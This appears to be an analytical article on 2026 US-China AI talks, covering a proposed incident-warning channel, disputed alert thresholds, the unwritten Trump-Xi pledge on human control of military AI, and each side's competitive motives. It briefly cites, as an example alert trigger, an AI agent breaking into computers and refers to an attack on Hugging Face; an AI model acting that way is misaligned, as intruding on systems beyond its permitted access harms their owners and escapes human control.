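Bessent described the plans in a speech early that month. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be a change from earlier in 2026, when, as Transformer noted, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

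On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements about the incident channel still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, consultant Paul Triolo said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

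Triolo's threshold would have required a warning about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face if Hugging Face's computers had been in China, even though the attack did little damage, whereas Chan's probably wouldn't have. A low threshold gives earlier warning but also reveals more about a country's laboratories, which makes governments reluctant to use it.

Triolo added that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. China already requires this. California's law sends reports to a state office, so the US government may need a federal rule before it can reliably warn China about an accident at an American company.

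Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version, that a person should be involved in launching any "major military operation". A drone that picks its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would violate the broader version but not the narrower one.

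VOA reports that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. It will be hard to hold anyone to the promise because it is unwritten and there are two American versions of it, but it goes beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

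The formal round of talks due in November had not yet taken place two days before the leaders met. There seems to be no public report that it took place in November or December.

Each government's view of the other limits what these talks can achieve. The American side thinks it is ahead and wants to stay there. Bessent called American laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). A government that believes safety comes from being ahead will readily discuss accidents with a rival, but has little reason to discuss limits on its own progress.

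To Beijing, America's wish to stay ahead can look like an attempt to keep China behind permanently. In a passage that Alberto quotes, Global Times said that Amodei's proposal aimed "to curb China's AI development". The charge is unfair to his concern about safety, but he does want to keep export controls in place while America seeks China's cooperation. A Chinese official who fully accepted his warning about AI could still suspect that a slowdown on those terms would prevent China from ever catching up.

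Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA). If that belief is the obstacle, a wider American lead might make China readier to accept limits, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but it would also make the United States less interested in offering any. Warnings about accidents are easier to agree on because both countries can benefit from them without giving up their competitive position.
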